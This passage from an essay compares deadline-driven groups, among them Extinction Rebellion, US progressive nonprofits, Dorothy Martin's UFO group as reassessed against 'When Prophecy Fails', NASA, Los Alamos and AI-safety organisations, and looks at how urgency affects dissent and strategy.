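
Hallam left in 2020, and activists who preferred blocking roads and getting arrested went on to found groups such as Insulate Britain. At the end of 2022 Extinction Rebellion announced that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic, at least for a time. The argument over tactics had ended partly in a split, which probably left each group more united than the original movement. A visitor to one of the new groups might have mistaken that unity for conformity, though it came largely from people choosing the group whose tactics they already preferred.

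### When "urgent" becomes an accusation

In many American progressive organisations, staff fought their leaders so persistently that other work slowed or stopped. Ryan Grim described this in *Elephant in the Zoom* (The Intercept, 2022), based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former executive directors. One said internal conflict took up 90 to 95% of his time in his last nine months in the job, when it had once taken 30% at most.

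The groups had a mission and, from 2021, a firm deadline, because Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress but could lose their majority at the next election. A congressional aide complained to Grim that groups were spending money on campaigns that had no chance of reaching a vote while a climate bill was still possible.

One of the disputes began at the Guttmacher Institute, which does research on abortion, in June 2020, the week after a policeman murdered George Floyd. A manager wanted to discuss how the institute's work could counter racism, but staff wanted to discuss how it treated its own employees, and their suggestions included looser deadlines. The manager called them self-centred. Many of the staff believed that managers were exploiting their commitment to the mission and letting mistreatment go unchecked. If they were right, that commitment had discouraged staff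 from complaining for years before the dispute.

On 2 May 2022 Guttmacher's employees announced that they were forming a union. That night Politico published a draft Supreme Court ruling that would end the constitutional right to abortion, and the next morning the staff went back to campaigning for their union. Loretta Ross, a veteran of the reproductive rights movement, told Grim that they couldn't identify the main threat. But the institute's managers could have ended that dispute by recognising the union, and the institute could have studied abortion at the same time.

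Staff also objected to urgency. One executive director, who is Black, mimicked the complaint for Grim: "It's white supremacy culture! It's urgent!" He answered that nobody can move Election Day. The complaint draws on an essay by Tema Okun, an anti-racism trainer for organisations. She lists a sense of urgency among the habits of what she calls white supremacy culture, because constant hurry leaves no time to include people or think a decision through.

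Apart from the label, Okun's objection is close to the worry about short AGI timelines. It's fair when a manager has invented the deadline, but weak when the deadline is an election. Maurice Mitchell, who directs the Working Families Party, a progressive political organisation, says in *Building Resilient Organizations* that people have sometimes used Okun's essay to resist accountability for results and timeliness.

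He also describes a "small war" in which activists prioritize fights with their own managers over fights with powerful opponents, because the managers are within reach. A former director similarly told Grim that a person who can't end racism alone can still get a manager fired. Mitchell also describes "maximalism", the habit of treating any demand short of the ideal as a betrayal. In a group with that habit, someone who thinks a smaller demand would work better has good reason to keep quiet.

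People can therefore rebel against their leaders while conforming to their colleagues. In 2017 the American Civil Liberties Union defended the right of white nationalists to march in Charlottesville, where one of the demonstrators drove into a crowd and killed a woman. About 200 employees later signed a letter attacking the legal director's defence of that decision. One of the organisation's lawyers said of the atmosphere there, "You hesitate before you question a belief that is ascendant among your peer group." Measuring dissent there by how often staff defied their bosses would have shown plenty of it, but would have missed the people who disagreed with their colleagues.

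Several directors told Grim that they responded by trying to screen out applicants who might cause turmoil, and Bernie Sanders told the leaders of his 2020 presidential campaign to "stop hiring activists". If this works, their offices will become calmer because of who they hire, but they may lose some useful critics along with the disruptive ones.

Grim's sources were mostly managers, who had reason to blame their staff, and most spoke anonymously. The Connector's *Breaking the Social Justice "Doom Loop"* notes that his article caused heated argument, some of it about how advocacy groups had behaved. Grim accepts that many of the injustices were real and that many of the groups were badly run. Nobody has shown that Congress would have passed more laws if the groups had avoided internal conflict. The effect of the deadline is also hard to separate from those of the pandemic, remote work and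 the protests of 2020.

Mitchell doesn't want staff to stop objecting. He recommends clear rules about who decides what, regular evaluation of leaders by the people who report to them, and union recognition. He also wants leaders to explain to junior staff the assumptions behind their strategy, and to give a reason whenever they have to keep something secret. In *How (Not) to Dismantle White Supremacy*, Diaminah, Nakagawa and colleagues (2023) read his essay mainly as a call to clarify ideology and strategy. A group that has done so can at least tell whether an argument is about its strategy or about something else.

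### When the date passes

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the best-known account of what happens to a group when its deadline arrives. It describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens were sending her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

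No saucers came. Early that morning Martin announced a new message that the flood had been cancelled because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, her committed followers then believed more firmly and began seeking the publicity and converts they had avoided. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they believe conflicts with what they know or have done. Winning converts would ease the discomfort by making the belief seem more plausible.

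In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Thomas Kelly (2025) checked this story against the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed. He found that the group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and leading member, had written to editors about the flood, and according to the notes, Martin said her job until the cataclysm was to gather in recruits. *When Prophecy Fails* also treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. The book counts this as a quiet period, but presents the hour and a half she spent with an air force sergeant on 18 December as a recruitment drive.

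The researchers had also influenced the group. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead, who had just lost his job for promoting her teachings, followed him and said that he had given up just about everything and couldn't let himself doubt. Riecken went back in and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the light only after that. The researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

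An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting and no leadership. The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

Kelly's conclusion that every major claim in the book is false goes a little too far. By his own account, members held on to the new message for up to several days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted. Martin and the Laugheads also kept believing in psychic messages from aliens. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that their commitment to those beliefs had deepened, and that flaws in the study damage the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly seems to think. The theory also rests on many laboratory experiments.

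Kelly replies in effect that the book was about a particular prophecy, which the believers gave up. He and Gulyas could both be right, because people can give up a date and keep the wider belief behind it. Sometimes they should do this. For example, a researcher who wrongly expected AGI by 2022 had reason to distrust her forecasting, but not necessarily to stop thinking that AI is dangerous.

Later studies mostly found no surge in recruiting. Kelly cites research on a Pentecostal group that didn't start recruiting, a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses, whose recruiting suffered. The Witnesses still survived as a movement. A 1999 review by Lorne Dawson, quoted in Aphelis' *If six o'clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes*, concluded that many groups outlive a failed prophecy, for more complicated reasons than Festinger and his colleagues implied.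 Kelly also disputes this, arguing in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that scholars overlook groups that vanished and that the most common outcome is that the group ends. He found that groups do better when their prophecy rests on a widely accepted authority such as scripture than when it rests on a leader's private revelation.

So we shouldn't expect a missed deadline to make a group more fanatical. Laughead's speech, though Riecken prompted it, is still good evidence that someone who has given up a career for a belief can feel unable to question it, at least for a night. The AGI forecasts of 2017 haven't yet put anyone in quite that position, because a range of 5 to 15 years doesn't end on a specific day.

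### The groups compared

An outside test seems to help a group change course only if it measures the thing people doubt. Martin's prophecy failed publicly. NASA's shuttles kept coming back, which reassured managers about damage that should have worried them. Progressive groups could count votes in Congress, but one leader told Grim that foundations kept funding them whether they won or lost.

A question mark in the table means the evidence is thin. The groups are a poor sample, since most became known because something went wrong.

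| Group | Source of deadline | Outside test of progress | Cost of leaving | Channel for dissent | What happened to strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI and CFAR | Members' own AGI forecasts | Very little | Job, and often friends or housing (?) | Leaders and a public forum; secrecy between projects | MIRI dropped its main research in 2020 and turned to policy; CFAR closed its workshops for years, then changed them |
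| Leverage | Promise to a funder | Some for practical teams, none for psychology | Job, home, friends, sometimes a visa | Trainers and the founder (?) | Founder ended the project in 2019 |
| AI companies | Guesses about rivals | Good for capability, poor for safety | Shares for some; other jobs easy to find | Open letters and resignations; internal channels (?) | Race continues, with pauses |
| Los Alamos | Fear of Germany, then war with Japan | The bomb test | Suspicion and enforced silence | A few meetings; army blocked petitions | Purpose changed, work continued |
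| NASA | Managers' schedule | Flights and hardware | Career (?) | Formal reviews and chain of command | Kept flying until each accident |
| Extinction Rebellion | IPCC range and its own 2025 target | Emissions and government policy | Low for most (?) | Polls and assemblies, not binding | Rethink, split, later a change of tactics |
| Progressive organisations | Elections | Votes and laws | Job (?) | Staff letters, unions, social media | Work stalled in many (?) |
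| Martin's group | Leader's messages | The date itself | High for the Laugheads, less for others (?) | Little known (?) | Prophecy abandoned, group dissolved |
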